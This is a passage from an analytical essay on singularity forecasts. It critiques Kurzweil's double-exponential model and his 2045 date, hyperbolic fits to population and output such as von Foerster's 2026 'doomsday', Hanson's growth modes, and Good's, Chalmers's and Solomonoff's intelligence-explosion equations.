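N = c₃e^(c₄t), so dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) × W

The growth rate is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which rises exponentially, so W is a double exponential. The 2001 essay starts from the same premises but contains an error in the solution, which the book corrects. The essay's final formula raises a number to a multiple of t and then raises the result to another multiple of t, which leaves t² in the exponent. With that formula, W still grows faster than exponentially, but its growth rate rises only linearly.

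The faster growth comes entirely from resources (N), whose path Kurzweil assumes. Sandberg asks why resources should grow at a fixed rate instead of growing with knowledge (W), since a more knowledgeable world is presumably richer. If N is proportional to W, the equation becomes dW/dt ∝ W², and knowledge goes to infinity at a finite date.

Kurzweil already knew this. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), a written dialogue with the philosopher Max More, he made that very change and got a curve with an asymptote. He also recounted an exchange with Moravec, who had written to him in February 1999 that his model was too pessimistic. Moravec pointed out that independent innovations multiply each other. If a new algorithm halves the computation a task needs and a new chip design doubles the computation from the same number of gates, the two together give a factor of four. Computing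 power would then rise as the exponential of knowledge:

V = e^W and dW/dt = V, so V = −1/t for t below 0

This curve rises slowly for a long time, looks roughly exponential around t = −1, and goes to infinity at t = 0. Moravec conceded that the assumption was too strong, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. But he still found an asymptote when he weakened the formula, for instance to the exponential of the square root of W. The two men agreed that the true relationship lay somewhere between V = e^W and V = c₁W.

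In a later discussion with Moravec and Vinge, which Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil proposed a compromise based on the value of networks. If the Internet doubles in size, it serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises by much less than double. He took the value to each user to grow with the logarithm of the number of users, which makes the value of the whole network proportional to n log n. The appendix applies the same form to knowledge:

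dW/dt = W + W ln W

To solve this, divide by W and write u for ln W. The equation becomes du/dt = 1 + u, and if W starts at 1, then u = e^t − 1 and

W = e^(e^t − 1)

The appendix gives e^(e^t), which solves the equation without the separate W term. The two solutions differ only by a constant factor, and both are double exponentials. The growth rate at time t is e^t, so there is no asymptote, although a slightly stronger logarithmic term would produce one.

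Kurzweil gives two reasons for stopping at W log W. The historical data fit a double exponential, and he finds it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge, given apparently finite resources of matter and energy". The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because finite resources would soon end double-exponential growth too. If time is measured so that the growth rate starts at 100% per unit, W grows by a factor of 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, in about 5.2 units. The network argument is also a loose fit, because it concerns how much users value a network, while the equation depends on how fast people discover things.

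Still, the choice reflects Kurzweil's belief, stated in both the essay and the book, that growth rates remain finite, however large. He writes that technology will appear to expand at infinite speed, but only to people who have not enhanced their minds. Max More had contrasted two views of the singularity, a "wall" beyond which nobody can see and a "surge", a brief but continuous transition. Kurzweil called the surge the conservative view. He found the other view difficult to imagine, so he assumed that formulas with an asymptote stop applying just short of it. His position is the middle-strength version of the rate claim, in which growth is faster than exponential but has no asymptote.

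### How the curve gives 2045

A curve that never reaches a vertical asymptote has no date built into it. To get one, Kurzweil extends the computing trend and picks a level that it has to reach. His fit to the twentieth-century machines is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

where S is the number of calculations per second (cps) that $1,000 buys. He puts the human brain at 10^16 cps and humankind, counted as ten billion brains, at 10^26. The formula gives these values:

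| Year | cps for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14.5 months |
| 2023 | 10^16, one human brain | 10.9 months |
| 2045 | 2 × 10^24 | 8.3 months |
| 2049 | 10^26, all human brains | 7.9 months |
| 2100 | 2 × 10^58 | 4.3 months |

In the last row, $1,000 buys more than a hundred million calculations per second for every atom in the Earth. This is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's 2001 assurance that computing would not approach physical limits this century, and is a reason for caution about extending the formula.

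*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs how the book gets from such figures to a date. Kurzweil expects the computing power that people add each year to roughly equal that of all living human brains by the early 2030s. He doesn't place the singularity then because the expansion of intelligence will not yet be profound enough. He places it in the mid-2040s, when he expects the computing power added each year to be a billion times greater. The date is therefore one he chose, and in an interview he said "I set the date" as 2045.

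Kurzweil is right that even a large error in estimating the brain's computing needs would not move his forecast much, provided that his curve is right. He notes that simulating every neuron in detail might take 10^19 cps instead of 10^16. On his curve, that thousandfold increase delays the $1,000 brain only from 2023 to about 2031. At a steady doubling every two years, the delay would be 20 years.

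His own figures give a date of about 2049 rather than 2045. A billion times the capacity of all human brains is 10^35 cps. At a trillion dollars a year, roughly what people were already spending on computing according to the appendix, $1,000 would have to buy 10^26 cps, which the appendix projects for about 2049. In 2045, the same spending would buy about 24 million times the capacity of all human brains, and reaching a billion times would take about $40 trillion a year. The formula also puts the earlier milestone, one humankind's worth of new computing each year, at around 2026, well before the early 2030s. Four years is a small gap for a forecast of this kind, but it matters here because nothing in particular is supposed to happen at a factor of a billion.

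Kurzweil never says what that would be. AI Impacts grants that the number might serve as an upper bound, since something disruptive should have happened by the time it is reached, but sees no reason why the events of the early 2030s wouldn't be disruptive enough. I. J. Good's machine needed only to be better than people at designing machines, and if that is enough to transform the world, 2045 is far too late. The date could also be far too early if hardware isn't the bottleneck.

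Kurzweil accepts that hardware alone is not enough. He expects the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, in time for a computer to pass as human in conversation by 2029, and he expects the other technologies to mature in the years after that. But in the dialogue with More, he estimated that software development productivity doubles only about every six years. At that pace it would rise roughly 140-fold between 2002 and 2045, while his computing curve rises by a factor of more than 10^14. A threshold in calculations per second therefore measures hardware, the part of the system he expects to improve fastest.

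More's own objections were about people. Electricity and the telephone took decades to spread, and companies that bought new software often failed to reorganise around it, so he expected the slower parts of society to hold back the faster ones. Kurzweil answered that adoption times were shrinking too, and that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely affected the trend. More still thought the middle of the century was the best guess, so their dates differed by only about five years. He reached his date without a curve, which suggests that the curve adds little to the prediction.

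Kurzweil has kept the same date since then but changed his description of it. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical essay, quotes him as saying that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines. According to the publisher's description of his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expects AI to exceed human intelligence by the end of the decade and brain connections to enhance human intelligence "a millionfold" by 2045. These figures may measure different things, since one person's gain isn't the same as a year's output of computing. If they measure the same thing, the threshold has dropped by a factor of a thousand, and on his curve the date should have moved by about seven years.

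The computing trend, at least, has continued. The New Republic's *The Prophet*, an article about Kurzweil, reports that computing power grew 20 quadrillion times in 80 years. That is about 54 doublings, or one every 18 months on average. The average doesn't show whether the doubling time kept falling, because exponential growth with a constant doubling time of 18 months would give the same total.

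### Is there a singularity in the curve?

The computer scientist Ed Felten objected to the word "singularity." In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he pointed out that exponential growth is common and not strange. A bank account at 1% interest grows exponentially, doubling about every 70 years, and computers differ only in how quickly they double. Exponential growth is not enough to produce a literal singularity, and Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect one.

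Kurzweil can agree with nearly all of this, since he doesn't believe in a literal singularity either. But he differs with Felten's further remark that virtually nothing in nature or society grows super-exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed that remark in a comment under the post, citing the long-run history of population and output. Other writers have fitted hyperbolas to that history.

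Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, raises a stronger objection to the date. He argues in his essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* that an exponential curve looks the same from every point on it. If a quantity doubles every year, a chart that ends today and marks today's value as 100 will show 50 for last year, 25 for the year before, and about 0.1 for ten years ago. The curve seems to lie flat for years and then shoot up at the right-hand edge. A chart drawn the same way in twenty years, when the quantity is about a million times larger, will have the same numbers on it, so people in 1985, 2005 and 2045 would all think they were just past the bend.

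Kurzweil calls this bend the "knee of the curve" and wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach it. But where an exponential curve appears to bend depends only on the scale of the chart. If the vertical axis covers a range a thousand times larger, the bend appears about ten doublings later.

Kurzweil's best reply is that his curve is a double exponential, so its doubling time keeps falling and it does not look the same everywhere. That is true, but it helps him very little, because the curve alone still doesn't single out 2045. By his formula, the doubling time falls from 14.5 months in 2000 to 8.3 months in 2045, and it shortens by only about three days during 2045 itself.

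Steady growth can still lead to a sudden event if it reaches a fixed limit. Kurzweil tells a story about a man whose lake has lily pads that double every few days. They cover less than 1% of the water when he leaves on holiday, and when he returns a few weeks later they cover all of it and his fish are dead. The pads grew at the same rate throughout, and the fish died because the lake was a fixed size. In Kurzweil's theory, the limit is the unaided human mind, which is why he keeps saying that growth will look vertical to people who have not enhanced theirs. This answers Kelly, but it means that the date depends on where human abilities lie in relation to the curve, which can't be worked out from the curve alone.

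### The milestone charts

The history of computing covers only about a century, so Kurzweil uses lists of milestones to show that acceleration is as old as life. He plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, using logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fall near a straight line that runs from the origin of life, which came two billion years before complex cells, to the personal computer, which came fourteen years before the World Wide Web.

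Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), a column sympathetic to the idea of intelligent machines, called the basic hardware and software trends "pretty indisputable" but objected to one of Kurzweil's charts of accelerating inventions. The obvious worry is that the choice of events determines the result. Kurzweil responded by combining fifteen lists from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The line on the chart became thicker because the lists give different dates, but its direction stayed the same.

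He also used the work of the physicist Theodore Modis, who had grouped the events from such lists into 28 milestones. As Sandberg recounts, Modis assumed that the jump in complexity at each milestone was inversely proportional to the wait for the next one, and found that an S-shaped logistic curve fitted best, with the present near its inflexion point. Kurzweil replotted the data and concluded instead that the rate of paradigm shifts was doubling every decade. Modis later attacked Kurzweil's method, the independence of the data and the general assumption that technological growth accelerates.

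It is hard to tell from the data whether progress is exponential or follows an S-curve, since the lower half of an S-curve looks very much like an exponential. Modis seems to be right that the fifteen lists in Kurzweil's chart aren't independent. Two of them carry Modis's name, although he worked from lists that other people had compiled.

Fifteen separate authors could still share a bias toward recent events. Sandberg notes that people have more information about recent times and may find events close to them more dramatic. An author who lists as many events from the last fifty years as from the previous five hundred will find acceleration whether or not it occurred.

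Kurzweil's chart makes this worse by measuring time backwards from the present. After life began about four billion years ago, and again after the personal computer appeared in about 1976, the wait for the next milestone was about half the time left until the book came out. If that pattern continued from the World Wide Web in about 1990, the next milestones would come after about seven years, then three and a half, then less than two, with infinitely many by about 2005, which Kurzweil does not believe. The line converges on 2005 because he drew it then, and a list made in 1905 with the same bias towards recent events would converge on 1905.

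A real acceleration towards 2045 would produce almost the same points for anything older than a few centuries, because adding forty years to ten thousand makes no visible difference on the chart. The two explanations give different points only in the last few decades, where there has been the least time to judge which events mattered.

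## Hyperbolic growth in the historical record

Fitting a hyperbola to past growth produces a date without the threshold that Kurzweil had to choose for his curve. If population or output has followed C/(T − t), fitting the formula to past data gives both C and T, the date at which the formula becomes infinite. Nobody has to decide how clever a machine must be or how much computing is enough. This is the one case in which a claim about the rate of growth is also a claim about timing. Several researchers have fitted such curves to centuries or millennia of data, and the best known of their dates has now passed.

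### Friday, 13 November 2026

Most populations grow more slowly as they get crowded. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they have to compete for food, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a short paper in the journal *Science*, proposed that people are different because they can communicate. A large population may cooperate against nature better than a small one, so growth per head might rise with numbers. They wrote this as

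(1/N) dN/dt = aN^(1/k), which gives N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where N is world population and t₀ is the date at which it becomes infinite. Then they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the constants that fitted best:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is practically an ordinary hyperbola, and it typically misses the population estimates by only about 7%. The asymptote falls at 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, and von Foerster's paper gives a margin of 5.5 years on either side. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

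On a hyperbola, population doubles whenever the time left halves, much as computer power does in Yudkowsky's series. In *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, Shendruk (2026) gives the resulting doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, because they expected technology to go on feeding everybody, as it had for a hundred generations.

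| Year | Population by the formula | Growth rate by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 1.5% a year | 3 billion |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 1.9% | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 2.5% | 5 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 3.7% | just over 6 billion |
| 2011 | 11.6 billion | 6.2% | 7 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 14% | just under 8 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | infinite | 8.3 billion |

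The actual figures up to 2011 follow the United Nations milestones listed on the website FindEasy. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* dates the eighth billion to 15 November 2022, and StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) gives the 2026 figure. The formula was about an eighth too high for 2000 and more than three times too high for 2020. Moving the asymptote later by the 5.5-year margin of error, to 2032, and leaving the other constants unchanged still gives almost 15 billion people in 2020.

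The table shows that population was above the formula's curve for most of the period before about 1993, when the curve caught up and then rose far above population. The formula still has a reputation for having worked until the 1990s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it was relatively accurate until about 1993. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that the formula beat conventional projections, which were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s.

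The failure is visible much earlier in growth rates. Under the formula, population growth would have reached 2.1% a year in about 1980 and kept rising. Actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968, eight years after the paper came out, and is now 0.83%. The population stayed fairly close to the curve for another 25 years only because it had started above the curve and was still growing quickly.

People began having fewer children. Countries that develop usually go through a demographic transition, in which death rates fall first, birth rates fall some decades later, and population grows very fast in between. Part of the acceleration that von Foerster saw in the twentieth century was therefore probably temporary, since it came from a gap between birth and death rates that would later close.

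Von Foerster's paper discusses cutting the average family to just above two children, so Cohen isn't quite fair to say that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. But the paper supposes that society would need a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", and mentions laws and heavy taxes on larger families. In most countries, birth rates fell without such drastic measures. The United Nations (2024) projects that world population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

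### Why more people might mean faster growth

Von Foerster's idea about cooperation was rather vague. The economist Michael Kremer gave a more exact reason in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. Sandberg sets out the equations, which begin with output:

Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1

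Y is output, A is technology and L is population. Doubling the population less than doubles output, because the amount of land stays the same. Kremer assumed that population rises whenever people have more than they need to survive, so that output per person always returns to a subsistence level, ȳ. Setting Y/L equal to ȳ and solving for L gives

L = constant × A^((1−α)/α)

Population therefore grows (1−α)/α times as fast as technology. Kremer also assumed that everyone is equally likely to have an idea and that each idea improves technology by the same proportion:

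dA/dt = BLA

So technology grows at the rate BL, and population grows at (1−α)/α times that rate:

(1/L) dL/dt = cL, and so dL/dt = cL², where c = B(1−α)/α

Population growth in this model is proportional to the square of the population, because more people have more children and also produce more of the ideas that allow the world to support a larger population. A population of 200 million therefore adds four times as many people a year as a population of 100 million. The solution is L = 1/(c(T − t)), where L is population, t is time, c is a constant and T is the date at which population would become infinite. This is the doomsday curve with an exponent of exactly 1.

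On this curve, the time left before the asymptote is always 1 divided by the growth rate. In 1968, when population was growing at 2.1% a year, that was about 48 years, which implies a date of 2016. In 2026, at 0.83% a year, it is about 120 years, which implies 2146. The implied date has moved 130 years later in 58 years.

Kremer tested the model with population estimates going back to one million BCE. For most of that time, the population grew faster when it was larger, as the model predicts. This stopped being true only in the late twentieth century.

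He also found a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions should have developed technology faster over the next ten thousand years or so. By about 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

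This ranking of regions is clever because it doesn't require anyone to know how fast population grew in 5000 BCE. But it has only five cases, and the Old World also had more plants and animals suitable for farming. The ranking supports the link from people to ideas but doesn't show how strong the link is. An asymptote requires population growth to rise in proportion to some power of population greater than 1, and a ranking can't show what that power is. Kremer didn't expect population to go to infinity. In a fuller version of his model, population growth falls once people become rich enough.

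### The later dates

Physicists and economists kept fitting the curve after 1960, with more data and different methods. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette (2001) fitted power laws to all three kinds of data and found the data compatible with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They took the peak in population growth around 1970 as a sign that the transition to a new regime had begun.

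The physicist Victor Yakovenko recounts in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) that Johansen and Sornette tried fitting the population data with asymptotes in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. He thinks all three are close enough to 1, given the scatter in the data, to be consistent with a simple hyperbola. A forecaster who is free to adjust the exponent can therefore move the date by twenty years and still fit the data.

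David Roodman produced the most careful of these estimates, for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He used world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 because he considered output a better indicator than population of how much a society can innovate. Earlier work had mostly fitted smooth curves, but the Black Death and the world wars were large disruptions with lasting effects. So Roodman built a model in which growth tends to rise with the size of the economy, and random shocks move the economy onto a higher or lower path from which it continues.

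Roodman ran the model 10,000 times from 10,000 BCE and another 10,000 times from the actual output of 2019. He calculated that the median path from 10,000 BCE reached infinite output in 1527. Starting from 2019, the median year was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible without making it inevitable, but the chance that it would never happen was 1 in 10^69 in his model.

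The 16-year margin leaves out the most important possibility, that growth doesn't follow Roodman's equation, and his own check is evidence against the model. He fitted it to the data before a given year, then compared that year's actual output with the simulated paths. If the model were right, the percentiles of the actual figures would be spread evenly from low to high. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The last four figures, all since 1990, were low. Growth was therefore faster than the model predicted in the nineteenth century and has been slower in recent decades.

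Output has also been growing too slowly to follow the fitted line. To get from $74 trillion in 2019 to the $500 trillion the line reaches in 2037, it would have to grow about 11% a year. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. Roodman concludes that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could explode or collapse, and he doesn't treat 2047 as a forecast.

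| Work | Data | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | 24 population estimates, up to 1958 | 2026, ± 5.5 years |
| Johansen and Sornette, 2001 | Population, output and financial indices | 2052, ± 10 years |
| *Hominid evolution* (2010), a paper on human origins | Population from palaeolithic times | about 2040 |
| Roodman, 2020 | World output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2047, ± 16 years |
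| Yakovenko, 2025 | Population, 1700 to 2000 | 2030 |

The error margins of the dates estimated in 1960 and 2001 don't overlap. Most of the later estimates give later dates because once growth falls behind a hyperbola, refitting the curve with the new data pushes the asymptote back.

Yakovenko avoids this by letting the curve bend after 2000, and he finds a hyperbola only between 1700 and 2000. Before that, population grew faster than exponentially but much more slowly than it did later, along a curve with its own asymptote in the year 3130. The pace quadrupled in about 1693, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Somebody who extrapolated the earlier curve in 1700 would have predicted an asymptote eleven centuries too late. Von Foerster and colleagues had claimed that Elizabeth I, a hundred years earlier, could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years. Birchenall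 gives an example of the opposite error, in which an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the beginnings of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

Yakovenko's replacement for the asymptote also fits recent data poorly. He predicted that population would peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to about 5.8 billion by 2062. Population passed 8.23 billion in 2025, according to United Nations figures. He used World Bank data, which run slightly lower, but nothing suggests the steep fall his curve requires.

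Almost none of these writers expected anything to become infinite. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition (extended abstract)*, argue that a hyperbolic trend is best read as a sign that the trend will end. Some change of regime has to occur before the asymptote, because nothing can follow the curve past it. They also examined six long-run series on information technology and found that progress was faster than exponential in all six. A hyperbola fitted better than Kurzweil's double exponential in most cases.

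On this reading, T is the deadline for a change of regime. This is a sensible way to keep the mathematics, but it makes the date much less informative, because the curve doesn't show what the new regime will be or how long before T it will begin. For population, the new regime was a slowdown that began 58 years before T.

### Growth in steps

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson found that three periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last, fitted estimates of world output over about two million years better than a hyperbola did.

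| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |
| A further mode, if it is 144 to 246 times faster again | 9 to 16 days | |

In this history, the growth rate rose in steps, with no asymptote. A hyperbola fitted to the whole series would smooth over those steps. Trammell and Korinek's permanent increase in the growth rate is one such step.

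Hanson expects another step this century because output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode before the next one took over. A factor of 250 is about eight doublings, which take only 50 years at 6.3 years each. By that precedent, the industrial era should be nearing its end. Hanson said the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days.

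The argument is weak because it rests on two transitions. The better fit adds little support, since Hanson can adjust three growth rates and the timing of the changes between them, while a hyperbola has only a few constants. The 6.3-year doubling time is also hard to reconcile with recent growth. The world economy took 19 years over its latest doubling, and at that pace eight doublings would take about 150 years. Hanson could expect slower growth at first, because 6.3 years is his fit's figure for industry alone and industry takes over gradually in the fit, but the economy has shown no sign since 2000 of speeding up towards that rate.

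Still, Hanson's steps explain the errors in Roodman's hyperbolic model, which was too low for the nineteenth century and too high for the years since 1990. Economies that had recently jumped to a higher and then fairly steady growth rate would produce errors of that kind.

### How much the ancient numbers can show

Telling whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few jumps requires good figures for the distant past. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that no such figures exist. Estimates of early population are too unreliable to establish a steady link between population and growth in the millennia before industry. The same history could also consist of long stretches with little acceleration, interrupted by the arrival of farming and then industry.

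Historical population estimates involve some guesswork, as their compilers have acknowledged. Roodman quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose figures are widely used: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Estimates of world output are no more reliable. Roodman's series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, which is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, a standard guess at subsistence income. Until about 1800, most of the growth in such a series reflects population growth, so fitting a curve to both population and output doesn't provide two independent tests.

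One of the more striking results in this literature comes from *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), which found that world output from year 1 to 1973 almost perfectly matches the square of a hyperbola, as it would if output per person rose in proportion to population. But much of the early output data comes from assumptions about population and subsistence, and the series stops around when population growth turned down.

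Another problem is that Roodman's data are unevenly spaced, with 5,000 years between the first two figures and nine between the last two. A population that grows by 0.5% a year for two centuries nearly triples, but if famine or plague then undoes the gain, an average over 5,000 years shows hardly any growth. Ancient growth may look slow and smooth partly because the data are too sparse to show the booms and crashes.

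The ancient data are still good enough to show that population growth became much faster. In the estimates Yakovenko uses, population rose from 4.5 million in 10,000 BCE to 580 million around 1693, an average of about 0.04% a year. If the first figure were ten times too low, the average would be 0.02%. From 1693 to 2000 it was almost 0.8%. But the ancient data can't show whether growth followed a hyperbola, and the date of the singularity depends entirely on that.

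Defenders of the hyperbolic curve now limit it to the period with better data. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) notes that later researchers found exponents from 0.7 to 1, but it still calls the doomsday equation the best description of the first 290 years of the Industrial Revolution. Yakovenko's range, 1700 to 2000, is nearly the same. This is a far smaller claim than saying that growth followed the curve for two thousand years. A single shift from farming to industry, plus one demographic transition, could equally explain three centuries of rising growth rates followed by a fall.

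### Machines in place of children

Kremer knew that his loop was weak in rich countries, where people still have ideas and ideas still raise output, but more output no longer leads to more children. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, concludes that the slowdown in population growth cancelled the singularity that von Foerster's equation implied. He adds that AI might bring the singularity back, because it could turn money into researchers.

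The repair is easy to see in Kremer's equations. Suppose that machines do the research, that the number of machine researchers is proportional to output, and that output is proportional to technology. Then M = mA, where M is the number of machine researchers and m is a constant, and

dA/dt = BMA = BmA²

Substituting machines for children restores the squared term in the growth equation, and with it the asymptote. Machines are also ready to work sooner than children, who take twenty years to grow up. Economists have developed this basic idea in much more detailed models of automated research, and William Nordhaus has tested economic data for signs of such a take-off.

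There are ways to restore the loop without AI, though they seem weaker. Sandberg reports cyberneticist Francis Heylighen's view that people now have fewer children and invest more in each, so a smaller generation might have as many ideas as a larger one. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018), a paper on extraterrestrial intelligence, points out that subpopulations with even slightly higher growth rates can dominate the total within a few generations. That could end the population slowdown, but it would take a long time, and these groups' descendants might also have fewer children as they became richer.

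The machine version is the most plausible of these replies and may be right. It assumes that each researcher keeps improving technology by the same proportion, however advanced it already is, but Roodman suspects that important ideas may be getting harder to find. He also notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, so the slow growth since 1990 doesn't rule out another burst.

But a loop that runs on machines has its own asymptote, if it has one at all. Its date depends on when machines become able to do research, how good they are at it and how many of them a given amount of output can buy. Censuses and estimates of Roman grain production contain no information about any of these. The closeness of Roodman's 2047 to Kurzweil's 2045 is little evidence for either date, because Kurzweil chose his. To date a singularity driven by machine researchers, a forecaster has to estimate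 when those researchers will arrive, even though extrapolating the hyperbola was supposed to make that estimate unnecessary.

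## The intelligence explosion as a feedback loop

An intelligence explosion doesn't require progress to have accelerated in the past. Technology could have advanced at a constant rate for centuries, and progress would still speed up once machines could do the research that produces better machines. How much it would speed up depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

### Good's argument

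I. J. Good made the argument in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

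The main step is fairly convincing. People built the machine, so if it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to design a machine better than itself. But Good compared the machine with "any man", and computers are designed by large teams. A machine that outthinks every individual engineer might still be a worse designer than the thousands of engineers who built it, at least until there are many copies of it.

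The argument also doesn't establish how large the improvements will be. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, the next 110, then 115, then 117.5, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine is better than its designer, but none reaches 120. Because Good gave no duration for each step, his argument is also consistent with an explosion that takes a weekend or a thousand years. Later definitions usually mention speed without giving a number. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, describe a chain of events in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

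Yudkowsky compares the feedback loop to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers, on average, k further improvements of similar size, one improvement leads to k in the next round, k² in the round after that, and so on. If k is below 1, the total, including the first improvement, is 1/(1 − k). The loop then turns every improvement that people make into ten when k = 0.9, or a hundred when k = 0.99, before dying out. If k is above 1, each round is larger than the last and the process continues until something stops it.

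Even this condition doesn't produce a vertical asymptote unless the rounds also get shorter. If k is 1.5 and every round takes six months, the number of improvements per round rises by half every six months, which is exponential growth. If each improvement also multiplies the machine's ability by a fixed factor, ability grows as a double exponential.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument step by step in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He gave each step a deliberately loose time span.

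| Step | Claim | Time span |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | There will be AI at least as intelligent as people | "Before long", meaning within centuries |
| Premise 2 | If so, there will be AI more intelligent than any person | "Soon after", meaning within decades |
| Premise 3 | If so, there will be superintelligence, as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse | "Soon after", meaning within decades |
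| Conclusion | There will be superintelligence | "Before too long", meaning within centuries, give or take an extra one |

Every step includes the condition "absent defeaters", because wars, other disasters or a decision not to build such machines could stop the process.

Chalmers had two main arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it on a computer. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too.

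The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. A learning algorithm is probably extendible, because its designers can refine it or run it on more hardware. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible. Brain emulation is doubtful, because people could copy a brain perfectly without knowing how to make a better one.

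For the third premise, Chalmers assumed that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, 25 generations give more than a tenfold gain. If the gains are instead 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, the machines never get more than about 21% above the starting level. Chalmers thought denying this proportionality was one of the more promising ways to resist his argument. This premise is probably the weakest, because the argument gives no independent way to measure intelligence or the ability to design intelligent systems.

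Chalmers also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster machines design still faster ones. Either could happen without the other. If every generation takes two years of the machines' own working time and doubles their speed, infinitely many generations fit into four calendar years, as in Yudkowsky's halving series. If each generation is also 10% more intelligent, intelligence goes to infinity at the same moment. The asymptote comes entirely from the increase in speed, because at a constant speed the same 10% gains would give only exponential growth.

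### Solomonoff's clock

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, had already given the loop equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, compared machines with the whole community of computer scientists, not with a single person, which avoids the difficulty with Good's definition. Let c be the size of that community, machines included, with the human community counting as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also set to 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on machine researchers:

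dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = ac

With R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community. In the second equation, computers improve in proportion to the number of researchers. Solomonoff chose a = (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733, so that human researchers alone would double x every four years.

The two equations combine into one. Differentiating the first gives d²c/dt² = R dx/dt = ac × dc/dt, which is the rate of change of ac²/2. So dc/dt equals ac²/2 plus a constant, and the starting values fix the constant:

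dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

The squared term makes c reach infinity in a finite time for any positive R. That time is the integral of 1/(a(c² − 1)/2 + R) from c = 1 to infinity. Solomonoff's figures, which Sandberg repeats in his survey, are all slightly too high.

| Spending R | Years to the asymptote, Solomonoff | Years to the asymptote, by direct integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
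| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

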